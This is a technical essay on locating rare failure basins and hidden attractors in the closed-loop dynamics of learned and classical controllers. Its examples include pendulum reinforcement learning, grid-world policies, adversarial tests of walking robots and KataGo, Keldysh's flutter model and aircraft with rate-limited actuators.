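# Finding rare catastrophic basins in the closed-loop dynamics of learned controllers

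## The controller and its environment as one dynamical system

A controller is a rule that sets a machine's next action, such as how much torque a motor applies or how far a rudder turns, based on the machine's current condition. Engineers write many controllers by hand, but a learned controller gets its rule from training. The rule is usually a neural network whose parameters a computer has adjusted over thousands of simulated attempts at a task. The parameters are fixed after training, so the controller and the machine together form a dynamical system, meaning a system that evolves by a fixed rule. Such a system can have starting conditions that always lead to failure, even when the controller's average score is excellent.

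### States, policies and the closed loop

The state, written x, is a list of numbers that captures everything about the system that matters for what happens next. For a swinging pendulum two numbers are enough, the angle and the angular velocity. The policy, written π, is the controller's rule: it takes a state and returns an action. The environment is everything else, and its rule F takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Feed the policy's action into the environment's rule and the action drops out as a separate variable:

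x(t+1) = F(x(t), π(x(t))) = f(x(t))

The controller and environment together form the closed loop, and the function f is the closed-loop map, which determines each state from the one before. With noise, such as gusts of wind, f determines only the probabilities of the next state, but the definitions below assume there is no noise. Stability is a property of f as a whole, so it depends on both the controller and the environment. For example, a pendulum with its motor off has a stable resting position hanging down, but with a good controller it comes to rest pointing up.

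A trajectory is the sequence of states produced by applying f repeatedly from a starting state. An equilibrium is a state that f maps to itself. A cycle is a finite sequence of states that the system repeats in order. Equilibria, cycles and more complicated sets can all be attractors. Stony Brook University's lecture notes *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001) set three conditions for an attracting set: f maps the set onto itself, trajectories that start close enough stay close, and trajectories from some surrounding neighbourhood converge to it. The second condition is needed because trajectories can converge to a set without staying close to it. The notes give the example of a map of the circle in which every trajectory converges to one equilibrium, but a trajectory that starts just to one side of it goes all the way round the circle before returning.

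An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starts whose trajectories end at it. A basin is an open set, so every start in it is surrounded by a small ball of starts that end at the same attractor. A controller that fails from one start because of a bad attractor therefore also fails from a patch of starts around it. Two basins cannot overlap, and the surface that divides them is called the basin boundary, or the separatrix in Tedrake's (2009) MIT course notes. This boundary can be smooth or fractal. In *The Basins Zoo*, a catalogue of systems with several attractors, Wagemakers (2025) plots a damped pendulum under periodic forcing whose three basins share a single fractal boundary.

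The transient is the part of a trajectory before it settles. In Wagemakers' example, a tossed coin tumbles for a while and then comes to rest on one face. If its motion is deterministic, the initial flick determines which one.

When the number of states is finite, the attractors and their basins can be found by checking every state. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) does this for a trained policy that moves around a grid towards a chosen goal cell. The procedure starts from each cell and follows f until a cell repeats, which must happen because the number of cells is finite. The cells that repeat form the attractor, and every cell on the way there belongs to its basin. Each cell therefore lands in exactly one of three kinds of basin: that of the goal, that of a wrong cell where the policy gets stuck, or that of a cycle. Most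 controllers, though, act on continuous states, which can't be listed.

### A loop with one variable

Take an environment whose state is a single number, with zero as the goal:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(x(t)³ + u(t))

The cubic term pushes x away from zero, and the controller pushes back with the action u = −x. Substituting gives the closed loop:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³

The usual first check on such a loop is linear analysis, which approximates f near the equilibrium with a straight line. An equilibrium of a one-variable map attracts nearby states if the slope of f there lies between −1 and 1. The slope of this f is 0.5 + 1.5x², which is 0.5 at zero, so each step roughly halves any small error and the controller passes the check. At x = 0.1, the linear term contributes 0.05 to the next state and the cubic term only 0.0005.

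A start at 0.9 bears that out, as the state goes 0.9, 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31, 0.17 and on towards zero. From 1.1 it goes 1.1, 1.22, 1.51, 2.46, 8.67, 330. The loop has two more equilibria, at 1 and −1, where the slope is 2, so a small distance from either one roughly doubles at each step. These equilibria form the basin boundary, so every start between them converges to the goal and every start beyond them diverges. Near the boundary, a short test would show little difference between the two outcomes. After five steps, starts at 0.999 and 1.001 have only reached about 0.97 and 1.03.

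The goal in this loop is locally stable because it attracts all nearby states, but it is not globally stable because some states farther away are not attracted to it. The slope at the goal does not determine how far the attraction extends. If we multiply the cubic term by a factor α, the loop becomes 0.5x + 0.5αx³. The slope at zero is still 0.5 for every α, but the basin now runs from −1/√α to 1/√α. When α is 10,000, the basin extends only 0.01 on either side of the goal, and linear analysis still finds the goal locally stable.

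Engineers encountered this gap with steam engines. Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues (2020) recount in *The birth of the global stability theory* that about 75,000 engines in England had Watt governors (mechanical speed regulators) in 1868, and that accidents were common. In 1877 Ivan Vyshnegradsky, a professor in St Petersburg, worked out conditions for the stability of a linearised model of engine and governor. He conjectured that the same conditions ruled out unwanted oscillation from any starting state. Critics objected that a linear model could not establish this, and the scalar loop above shows why. Decades later, A.A. Andronov and A.G. Maier proved the conjecture for his particular governor.

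The standard tool for such proofs is the Lyapunov function, which generalises energy. A pendulum with friction loses mechanical energy whenever it moves, so we know it must end up at rest without solving for its path. A Lyapunov function V plays the same role in systems that have no natural energy. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory in some region.

For the scalar loop, V = x² works as a Lyapunov function. Each step multiplies x by (1 + x²)/2, which is less than 1 whenever x lies strictly between −1 and 1. V therefore falls at every step inside that interval, so every trajectory that starts there stays there and converges to zero. In *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) makes the same argument for the continuous-time system ẋ = −x + x³, which becomes the scalar loop when time advances in steps of 0.5, and notes that the proof covers the entire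 basin. This full coverage is lucky, because in general a Lyapunov function proves convergence on only part of the basin, and trajectories that start outside that part may or may not fail.

To extend the proof to every starting state, V must also grow without limit as the state moves far from the origin. Kuznetsov and colleagues reproduce E.A. Barbashin and N.N. Krasovsky's two-variable system from 1952, which shows why this condition is needed. The function V = x₂² + x₁²/(1 + x₁²) decreases along every trajectory except at the origin, yet some trajectories never converge to it. The x₁ term in V stays below 1 however large x₁ becomes, so x₁ can grow without limit while V keeps falling.

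### Reinforcement learning and the pendulum task

Reinforcement learning methods train a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines the return as the cumulative reward. One attempt at the task is an episode, which *DreamTest* (2026), a paper on testing trained agents, describes as ending when the task is complete, a failure occurs or time runs out. Each episode begins at a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return over that distribution. A region that contains one in a thousand starting states therefore has a thousandth of the weight in the training objective.

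A standard exercise for these methods is the torque-limited pendulum, and it will come up often. A rod hangs from a pivot with a motor on it, and the goal is to swing the rod upright and keep it there. With θ for the angle from upright, ω for the angular velocity and u for the torque, the default constants give the equation of motion

θ″ = 15 sin θ + 3u, with u between −2 and 2

which Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, write out with the simulator's two update rules. Every 0.05 seconds the simulator adds 0.05 × (15 sin θ + 3u) to ω, cuts the result off at 8 in either direction, and then adds 0.05ω to θ. The step length and the order of the updates are part of F, so changing them changes the closed loop.

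The torque limit makes the task hard. At full power the motor contributes 6 to the acceleration, against 15 from gravity when the rod is horizontal. The motor can hold the rod still only where |15 sin θ| ≤ 6, which is within about 24 degrees of the top or the bottom. If the controller only pushes towards the top, the rod will stall. The controller has to swing the rod back and forth to build up speed, then catch it near the top before it falls over the other side.

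The Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* documentation gives the reward at each step as −(θ² + 0.1ω² + 0.001u²). The maximum is zero, when the rod is upright and motionless and the motor is idle, and the minimum is about −16.27. An episode lasts 200 steps, or ten simulated seconds. The starting angle can be anything, but the starting velocity lies between −1 and 1, while the simulator allows velocities from −8 to 8. The starts therefore cover an eighth of the state space, and the policy encounters the rest only if a trajectory reaches it.

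### What a hundred test episodes can miss

Researchers commonly evaluate a trained controller by running it from fresh random starts and reporting the mean return. Cyranka and colleagues, for example, average over 100 episodes. Suppose the controller fails completely from a region that holds 0.1% of the starts. The probability that 100 independent tests all miss this region is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.905. Reducing that probability to 5% takes roughly 3,000 tests. The scalar loop has a failure region of this size if its starts are spread evenly between −1.001 and 1.001.

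The mean return gives no warning if no test lands in the failure region, and the region would barely change even the exact mean over all possible starts. The deep neural network that Cyranka and colleagues trained on the pendulum had a mean return of −149 over its 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 86. If 0.1% of starts led a controller like that to fail, and every failed episode collected the lowest possible reward at every step, for a return of about −3,255, the true mean would fall by about 3 points. That drop would be too small to detect from 100 episodes, because the standard error of their mean is already 8.6 points.

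How much a rare failure matters depends on what the controller runs. One bad start in a thousand matters little for a simulated pendulum. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues for testing even almost flawless agents, because a rare failure can be a disaster in safety-critical uses. Cyranka and colleagues proved that some pendulum controllers do have cycles that never reach the upright position, and they warn that mean return can be "a deceptive metric".

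Can methods from nonlinear dynamics and statistics find the regions from which a trained controller always fails, when those regions are too small for ordinary testing to hit? How large can the system be before these methods stop working?

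## What makes a failure region a basin, and what makes it rare

A controller can fail often without having a failure basin, which is a set of starting states from which the undisturbed loop always fails. "Collapse" can refer to at least four different events, and only two of them involve such a basin. A method that finds one kind of collapse can miss another.

### Four kinds of collapse

The loop may settle on a wrong attractor. The controller keeps acting and the machine keeps moving, like a pendulum swinging in a steady cycle, but the state never reaches the goal, however long the simulation runs. Researchers can search for such an attractor directly, or they can measure basin stability by sampling many initial states and checking where each one ends up.

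When the failure is a fall or a crash, the end state is obvious and the open question is which starts lead to it. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (Talele and Byl, 2019) sends every fall of a simulated two-legged robot to a single absorbing state, one that leads only to itself. This makes the fall an attractor in the model, and its basin contains every start from which the robot falls without a push. Sampling starts and methods for estimating small probabilities still work here, but there is no unknown attractor to search for. The robot enters the basin before it hits the floor, once it can no longer recover. *SafeFall* (2025), which describes a system for limiting the damage when humanoid robots fall, trains a fall predictor on this transition. Its 81,920 simulated trajectories include both recovery attempts from unstable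 postures and the falls that eventually follow.

A very long transient can look like failure if the episode ends before the trajectory reaches the goal. *Very long transients in globally coupled maps* simulated 100 units that all influence one another, and they took an average of tens of thousands of steps to reach an attractor, and in some cases millions. A pendulum episode lasts only 200 steps. The same delay can hide a failure that begins close to the basin boundary, as in the scalar loop. The remedy is to run the loop for longer, or to prove that the trajectory has entered a cycle.

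In noise-driven escape, the loop starts inside a good basin and would stay there if random disturbances did not carry it across the boundary. *On the mechanical contribution of head stabilization to passive dynamics* (2020) studies simulated walkers that have a stable gait on flat ground. If the slope varies randomly from step to step, the probability of a fall tends to 1 over time, however small the variation. Every start in such a system eventually fails, so it is not useful to ask which starts always fail.

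In *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, Lindner and Hellmann (2018) argue that the usual notions of attractor and basin lose their meaning under noise, and replace them with quantities that depend on a time scale, such as the expected share of time that a trajectory spends in a chosen set before a deadline. For a controller, the useful questions then become how long escape takes and which disturbances cause it. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), which classifies abrupt shifts in systems such as the climate, distinguishes shifts caused by noise from two other kinds, in which a changing parameter either destroys the attractor or moves it too fast for the state to follow. A worn motor could cause either of these, but it would also change the environment's rule F, which the definition of a failure basin holds fixed.

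### Two senses of rare

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, split the chance in an episode into two parts. X is the starting condition, which the tester can choose, and Z is all the other randomness in the agent and the environment. Write f(x) for the probability that an episode starting at x ends in failure. The overall failure probability is the average of f over the reference distribution of starts:

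p = E[f(X)]

Without noise, f(x) is either 0 or 1, so p is the share of starts that lie in a failure basin. With noise, f can be small everywhere and still give the same p. A failure rate of one in a thousand could mean that one start in a thousand fails every time, or that every start fails once in a thousand tries.

Rerunning a failed episode from the same start with fresh noise shows whether the start or the noise caused the failure. The episode fails again if the start was bad, and almost certainly succeeds if the failure came from unusual noise. An operator can keep a machine away from bad starts, but this doesn't prevent failures that can begin anywhere.

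In one task, Uesato and colleagues trained five agents to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 episodes of training, the median agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. Finding one failure by random testing therefore took, on average, more than a third as many episodes as training. Both the starting posture and Z were random, so the failure rate alone is not enough to determine which sense of rare applies.

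### Rarity depends on the reference distribution

In the scalar loop, about 0.1% of starting states fail when they are spread evenly between −1.001 and 1.001, but half fail when they are spread evenly between −2 and 2, even though the controller and its basins are the same. For this reason, Lindner and Hellmann define basin stability relative to a chosen probability measure over perturbations.

The choice of disturbances matters just as much. Talele and Byl trained a biped controller with random pushes and then computed the average number of steps before a fall under different mixes of pushes. With a 40% chance of a push, split between two forward pushes of 600 newtons at different moments of the gait, the robot never fell. It also never fell when the pushes were two backward ones of the same size. With the same 40% split among all four pushes, the robot fell after 32,260 steps on average,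 so testing each direction separately would have missed these falls.

The timing of a push also had a large effect. In another comparison, 2% of gait cycles included a push drawn from a list of twenty. The average number of cycles before a fall was 4,900 with the full list and 958,000 without the four pushes that came in the first tenth of a second of the cycle.

An adversary that chooses the disturbances can expose failures that standard tests miss. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied four standard push tests to a simple walking controller for a four-legged robot: a constant random push, random pushes every two seconds, maximum pushes in random directions, and a short impact. The forces reached up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, and none of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The researchers then trained a second neural network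 to choose pushes based on the robot's current state, within the same force limit, and it made the robot fall every time.

A thousand trials without a fall show, with 95% confidence, that the tested pushes cause a fall less than about 0.3% of the time. That figure applies only to pushes chosen without regard to what the robot is doing, so the adversary's success doesn't contradict it. People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each with a joystick, and only three made the robot fall.

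An obvious objection is that natural disturbances aren't chosen to make a robot fall. Shi and colleagues tried to address this by keeping their attacks realistic. They gave bad velocity commands to a stronger controller, one used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge (an underground robotics contest), and corrupted its estimate of its own tilt. Motion capture had shown natural tilt errors of almost 3 degrees on flat ground, so they limited the corruption to 3 degrees. The real robot lost its balance under the attack at 3 degrees but stayed up at 2. They conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is "non-negligible". But the experiment matches only the size of natural errors. To cause a fall, the errors must also arrive in a damaging order, and how often that happens is unknown.

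In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalized their adversary for every time step at which it interferes, which favors waiting for moments when the robot is vulnerable. They assume such moments are rare, which would also explain why random disturbances tend to miss them.

The most extreme case comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won over 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Such positions decided almost every game against the adversary, though they had hardly ever mattered against ordinary opponents.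 Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier exploitation of this weakness.

KataGo's opponent is part of its environment, so a new opponent changes F and creates a new closed loop, not just a new reference distribution. An adversary that reads a robot's state before pushing it also changes F. Such an adversary can prove that a path to failure exists within its limits, but not that the undisturbed loop has a failure basin.

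Training against the adversary helps, though often only against the attacks already found. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers almost every time, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, won 81% of its games against it. The new attacker did worse when the defender searched further ahead. After Shi and colleagues retrained the four-legged robot's simple controller against pushes from one side, a new adversary brought it down mainly with pushes from the other. But the stronger controller, after retraining, withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees.

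### Why "catastrophic" is a judgement about cost

The dynamics determine where each trajectory ends, but not how bad that outcome is. An unexpected attractor can be harmless. When Talele and Byl trained a biped controller without pushes, its gait on flat ground was chaotic and never settled into a regular cycle, but the motion stayed within bounds and the robot kept walking.

The Alignment Forum post *learning with catastrophes* reserves the word "catastrophe" for events that people would refuse to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. Uesato and colleagues quantify a similar judgement by imagining a company for which one accident caused by its car outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Such a company shouldn't deploy a car that crashes more than once in 100 million miles. If the company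 decided that an accident outweighs only a million miles, the acceptable crash rate for the same car on the same roads would be a hundred times higher.

The training reward is a poor substitute for deciding what counts as failure. Shi and colleagues rewarded their adversary for lowering the walking controller's own reward, but the adversary didn't make the robot fall. It learned to make the robot walk badly, because bad walking kept earning penalties while a fall earned zero. With rewards designed for the purpose, the adversary could cause falls, collisions between the robot's body and its own leg, or excessive motor torque, depending on how the rewards were weighted, so someone had to decide which of these counted as failure before the search could begin.

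### A grid small enough to count

Shalley Dash's *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* studies policies on grids, where a computer can check every start instead of sampling. A policy can move up, down, left or right, and it stays in place if it moves into a wall. A neural network estimates how promising each cell is for reaching a given goal, and the policy moves to the most promising cell within reach. The only reward comes from reaching the goal.

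The main setting was an open 8×8 grid with a limit of 16 steps. Dash also used a 12×12 grid and an 8×8 grid with a bottleneck, both with a limit of 24 steps. Each setting had 20 training runs of 500 episodes each, and the runs differed only in their random seed.

For a fixed goal, each cell has exactly one successor, so drawing an arrow from every cell to its successor gives a functional graph. Because the grid is finite, every path along the arrows ends in a cycle, which may be a single cell that leads to itself. Two cells linked by an arrow end in the same cycle, because the path from the first continues through the second. All the cells in a connected piece of the graph therefore end in the same cycle, so each piece contains exactly one cycle and is that cycle's basin.

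A non-goal cell that leads to itself is a spurious fixed point. Only a blocked move keeps the policy in place, so these cells lie against an edge or a wall that the policy pushes into forever. The other failures are cycles of two or more cells. The policy can always return to the cell it just left, so the estimated value can't fall over two steps. Unless two cells tie, every such cycle therefore has the policy stepping back and forth between just two cells.

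Dash distinguishes eventual success from success within the step limit. A cell can belong to the goal's basin and still count as a failure if the path takes too long, which is a small-scale case of the long transient. But almost all the failures were permanent. For the worst-performing goals in the main setting, policies succeeded from 9.5% of starts on average, while the goal's basin averaged 10.9% of the grid. Counting the goal cell as part of its basin accounts for the whole gap.

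Mean success in the main setting was 0.44, and individual seeds ranged from 0.26 to 0.67. Success rates during training did little to predict these differences. The best run had succeeded in 39% of its training episodes, and one of the two worst had succeeded in 41%.

To predict which goals would fail, Dash used local goal support, the fraction of a goal's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps straight into the goal. A goal counts as a failure if the policy reaches it from under a quarter of starts, and the rule predicts failure when support is 0.5 or less. In the main setting, 92.1% of the goals it flagged did fail (precision), and it flagged 92.9% of the goals that failed (recall).

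If the goal has zero support, meaning that no neighbouring cell leads into it, failure is certain, because any path to the goal must take its last step from a neighbouring cell. However, only 17% of the failures in the main setting had zero support.

Full support proves much less, because all the neighbours can lead into the goal while every cell farther out flows into a cycle elsewhere. The scalar loop is similar: it is stable near zero but diverges beyond 1. In the main setting, goals with full support had a mean success of 0.915. But 34 of them had success below 0.75, averaging 0.587, even though they were all away from the edges and had all four neighbours leading in.

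These failures are common. In the main setting, about 52% of the goals across all 20 runs met the definition of failure, so a few random tests would have exposed the problem. The case is useful because exact enumeration gives the outcome of every start with certainty, and would reveal even a failure basin of a single cell.

When states are continuous, this count can only be approximate. Talele and Byl approximate it for their biped by recording its state each time the left foot lands and merging states that lie close together into a mesh of points. For the controller trained without pushes, the mesh had 8,517 points at a merging distance of 0.8 and 28,757 at 0.6. The mesh can miss a failure basin narrower than the merging distance, because the basin's states may be merged into a neighbouring point. It also covers only states that the robot reaches under the pushes on the list.

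## Hidden attractors and how they are located

When a system has too many states to check one by one, its equilibria are a natural place to start looking for unwanted attractors. An equilibrium solves f(x) = x, or ẋ = 0 in continuous time, so a computer can often find it without simulation. The tester then starts trajectories near each equilibrium and watches where they settle. They start slightly away from the equilibrium because a simulation that starts exactly on an unstable one may stay there.

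Gennady Leonov and Nikolay Kuznetsov classified attractors by whether this test can reach them. *Hidden attractors in fundamental problems and engineering models* (Kuznetsov, 2015) gives the definition. An attractor is self-excited if its basin overlaps every neighbourhood of some equilibrium. Otherwise it is hidden, which means that every equilibrium has a ball around it containing no start that leads to the attractor, so trying more starts inside those balls will not find it.

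This test easily finds the scalar loop's failures, because they begin right beside its equilibria at 1 and −1. A system without equilibria has no starting points for the test, so all its attractors are hidden. Kuznetsov's early example is a motor driving an unbalanced weight, which Arnold Sommerfeld studied in 1902.

A hidden attractor's basin avoids every equilibrium but can still cover most of the state space, so hidden attractors are not necessarily rare. Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit with three state variables that can behave chaotically, has two hidden attractors for some component values. A brute-force scan in *Basins of Attraction* (2025) found both from a plane of starting states, where their basins swirl around a central region of states from which the circuit comes to rest. A small hidden basin is harder to find, since both the equilibrium test and a coarse scan can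 miss it. According to Kuznetsov, there is "no standard way of predicting" whether a system has hidden attractors.

### The conjectures of Aizerman and Kalman

Control engineers met hidden attractors because they hoped that linear checks would be enough. In 1944 A.I. Lurie and V.N. Postnikov studied loops of the form

ẋ = Px + qψ(r·x)

where P is a matrix and q and r are vectors. Everything here is linear except ψ, which takes a single number, the signal σ = r·x, and returns another. A rudder that follows small commands exactly but stops at a fixed angle fits this form.

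If we replace ψ(σ) with Kσ, where K is a constant gain, the loop becomes linear and its stability is easy to check. Suppose this linear loop is stable for every K between K₁ and K₂. In 1949 M.A. Aizerman asked whether the original loop must then be globally stable whenever the graph of ψ lies between the lines K₁σ and K₂σ. In 1957 Rudolf Kalman conjectured that it must be if the slope of ψ also stays between K₁ and K₂. He thought it "intuitively clear that the system must be monostable", meaning that every trajectory ends at the same equilibrium.

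Both conjectures are false. Kuznetsov and colleagues recount that in 1952 N.N. Krasovsky found a two-dimensional counterexample to Aizerman's conjecture in which trajectories go to infinity. In later counterexamples, a stable oscillation coexists with a single stable equilibrium. The oscillation is hidden because every trajectory that starts near the equilibrium returns to it.

In 1966, R.E. Fitts published a four-dimensional example, a loop that is stable with any positive gain. But *Hidden attractors in aircraft control systems with saturated inputs* (Andrievsky, Kudryashova and colleagues, 2017) reports that the loop has a hidden attractor when ψ is a switch that outputs only 1 or −1. In numerical work, Kuznetsov's survey *Theory of Hidden Oscillations and Stability of Control Systems* replaces such a switch with the smooth function tanh(100σ), and tanh is a common activation function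 in neural networks.

Most trained controllers act in discrete time steps, which makes the problem worse. In discrete time, counterexamples to Kalman's conjecture need only two dimensions, compared with four in continuous time.

### A worked case: wing flutter

Flutter is an oscillation in which a wing or tail draws energy from the air flowing past it, often until it breaks. Leonov and Kuznetsov (2018), in *On the Keldysh Problem of Flutter Suppression*, cite a count of about 150 crashes of new German aircraft models from flutter between 1935 and 1943. In 1944 the Soviet mathematician Mstislav Keldysh modelled a damper meant to prevent it:

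Jẍ + kx = −μẋ − (Φ + κẋ²) sign(ẋ)

Here x is the deflection, J the moment of inertia and k the stiffness. The damper contributes dry friction Φ and drag κẋ². The coefficient μ, which Keldysh wrote as λ − h, is the damper's linear friction minus the push from the air. When μ is negative, the air supplies more energy than the linear friction removes. Dry friction can hold the wing still wherever the spring force is at most Φ, so the model has a segment of equilibria from −Φ/k to Φ/k.

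Energy works as a Lyapunov function here. With V = ½(Jẋ² + kx²) and s for the speed |ẋ|, the model gives

V̇ = −s(κs² + μs + Φ)

If μ > −2√(Φκ), the bracket is positive at every speed, so the wing always comes to rest, which proves global stability.

Keldysh used harmonic balance, an approximation that assumes the wing swings in a sine wave of amplitude a. The energy gained and lost then has to cancel only over a whole cycle, not at every instant. For J = k = κ = 1 this requires

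(8/3)a² + πμa + 4Φ = 0

which has two positive solutions when μ is below about −2.08√Φ, or −2.08√(Φκ) in general. The larger solution is a stable cycle, the flutter itself. The smaller one is an unstable cycle that separates flutter from rest.

With Φ = 0.2, the proof covers μ above −0.894, and harmonic balance predicts cycles below −0.930. At μ ≈ −1.2987, the formula gives cycle amplitudes of about 1.30 and 0.23, and simulations by Kuznetsov and colleagues show both cycles. The equilibria run from −0.2 to 0.2, just inside the smaller, unstable cycle, so sufficiently small disturbances die out and the flutter is a hidden attractor.

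By Keldysh's account, the stable cycle attracts all starts outside the unstable one. If we spread starts evenly over deflections and speeds between −2 and 2, the amplitude estimate of 0.23 puts about 99% of them in the flutter basin. Random starts would therefore reveal the flutter almost at once, even though tests using only small pushes would show perfect damping.

Harmonic balance fails at Φ = 3 and μ ≈ −3.63, just past the threshold. It predicts cycles with amplitudes of about 2.40 and 1.88, but Leonov and Kuznetsov found neither in simulation. The equilibria here extend to 3, so a wing that swings out only 2.4 stops where dry friction can hold it, and it stays there. The 2020 survey by Kuznetsov and colleagues gives μ ≈ −0.937 for this run, but that value belongs to Φ = 0.2, and harmonic balance would predict no cycles with it at Φ = 3.

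Keldysh also considered a model with two degrees of freedom, and hence four state variables. In *On the analysis of hidden oscillations and multistability in the Keldysh model*, Kuznetsov, Andrievsky and colleagues detected five stable periodic motions in a four-dimensional version, four of them hidden.

### From a sine wave to a hidden attractor

The usual way to locate a hidden attractor is to start with an easier system whose attractor is known and gradually deform it into the real system. Andrievsky and colleagues describe the procedure for loops in Lurie's form.

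Begin by guessing that the signal σ follows a sine wave of frequency ω₀. A linear loop can sustain such a wave only if it sits exactly between growth and decay. So replace ψ(σ) with gσ, and choose the gain g so that the matrix P₀ = P + gqrᵀ has one pair of purely imaginary eigenvalues, ±iω₀, while the others have negative real parts. Both numbers come from the loop's transfer function, which describes how its linear part responds to each frequency:

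W(p) = rᵀ(P − pI)⁻¹q

The condition Im W(iω₀) = 0 fixes the frequency, and then g = −1/Re W(iω₀).

A linear loop of this kind can oscillate at any amplitude, so the amplitude has to come from ψ. Write φ(σ) = ψ(σ) − gσ for the part of ψ that the gain leaves out. The describing function averages this remainder against the wave over one cycle:

D(a) = ∫ φ(a cos ω₀t) cos ω₀t dt, with t from 0 to 2π/ω₀

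The predicted amplitude a₀ is the one at which D(a₀) = 0, where ψ acts on average just like the gain g.

*Localization of hidden Chua attractors by the describing function method* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2017) applies this method to Chua's circuit. There, ψ multiplies signals between −1 and 1 by 0.97 and clips anything outside that range. It clips more of a larger oscillation, so its average gain falls as the amplitude rises. The linear part of the circuit requires a frequency of ω₀ = 2.0392 and an average gain of g = 0.2098, which ψ has at an amplitude of 5.8576. Converting this oscillation into the circuit's three variables gives the starting state (5.8576, 0.3694, −8.3686).

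So far this is only an educated guess. To put it on firmer ground, multiply the remainder by a small number ε:

ẋ = P₀x + εqφ(r·x)

A theorem by Leonov and Kuznetsov guarantees a stable cycle close to the predicted one if ε is small enough and D crosses zero at a₀ in the right direction. At ε = 1, the terms containing g cancel, leaving the equation of the original loop.

The last stage is continuation, in which the tester raises ε to 1 in steps of, say, 0.1. At each step the simulation runs until the trajectory settles, and its last point becomes the starting point for the next value of ε. As long as the attractor moves only a little between steps, that point lies in the new attractor's basin, so the next run converges to it. The continuation ends early if the attractor loses stability and vanishes. If the attractor survives to ε = 1, the tester has a trajectory on an attractor of the real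 system, and can check whether it is hidden by starting simulations near each equilibrium and seeing whether any reach it.

Kuznetsov and colleagues did not need continuation to find hidden attractors in the Chua circuit. They started the real circuit directly from the predicted state, and it reached one of two mirror-image chaotic attractors. Both are hidden because trajectories that leave the circuit's two unstable equilibria either converge to the stable one or diverge to infinity. With different component values, the frequency condition had two solutions. One led to another pair of hidden chaotic attractors, and the other led to a hidden cycle in the same circuit.

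The original discovery was partly luck. Kuznetsov recalls in *Theory of Hidden Oscillations and Stability of Control Systems* that he needed an example for a lecture in 2009 and picked the circuit's parameters at random. The attractor he found was only weakly connected to the equilibria, and a small extra control term cut the connection. By 2011 he and his colleagues had used continuation to remove the extra term while keeping the attractor hidden.

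The describing function can also miss a real attractor. In the loops that Aizerman and Kalman considered, the average gain of ψ always lies between K₁ and K₂. The linear loop is stable for all those gains, so none of them can sustain an oscillation, and the method predicts none. This makes both conjectures look true, although they are false. Leonov and Kuznetsov had to adapt their theorem for these cases, and the adapted version covers only a special class of nonlinearities.

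Continuation can follow any parameter, not just ε. In *Scenario of the Birth of Hidden Attractors in the Chua Circuit*, Stankevich, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2017) scanned two of the circuit's parameters twice. In the first scan, they started every run near an equilibrium. In the second, they started each run from the last point of the previous run, which let them identify where hidden attractors exist.

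They also report a conjecture by Leon Chua, the circuit's inventor, about how such attractors arise. Suppose trajectories that start near an unstable equilibrium settle into an oscillation. As a parameter changes, the equilibrium may become stable while a small unstable cycle forms around it. This cycle keeps trajectories that start near the equilibrium from reaching the oscillation, which still exists but is now hidden. If the same thing can happen as a controller is tuned, making the goal stable could hide an oscillation without removing it.

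### Aircraft with limited actuators

Andrievsky and colleagues applied the procedure to an aircraft that is unstable in pitch without a controller. The controller sets the elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, in proportion to the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This loop would be linear and stable if the elevator could move at any speed, but the motors and hydraulics that move control surfaces have a maximum speed. With the elevator limited to 10 degrees per second, the procedure located a cycle. At one point on it, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air is about 32 degrees and the nose is pitching at about 55 degrees per second.

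It is unclear whether this cycle is an attractor, because Andrievsky and colleagues don't report its stability. It may well repel nearby trajectories, since a rate-limited elevator lags more as the swings grow. If so, the cycle would mark the edge of the region from which the aircraft recovers. A linear aircraft model is also doubtful at 32 degrees, where most wings would have stalled.

Andrievsky and colleagues' result for the X-15, an American research aircraft, is clearer. The controller is a simulated pilot who reacts to pitch errors with a delay of 0.2 seconds, and the elevator moves at up to 15 degrees per second. The loop has eight state variables. After ten steps of continuation, the trajectory had reached a stable cycle, which matches a known hazard called pilot-involved oscillation. Level flight is also stable. When they scaled a state on the cycle by 0.4, the aircraft settled,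 and when they scaled it by 1.2, the trajectory converged to the cycle.

Their third loop is the closest to one with a trained controller. A standard optimisation routine chose the gains of a controller that suppresses flutter by moving a flap on the wing's trailing edge. The routine minimised an objective computed from a linear model that left out the flap's 5-degree limit. The limit begins to matter at an initial pitch angle of about 4 degrees. From 7 degrees the wing still settles, but from 8 degrees it oscillates indefinitely. They call this oscillation hidden because linearisation at the rest state cannot reveal it. This test is looser than the definition of a hidden attractor, which covers every equilibrium.

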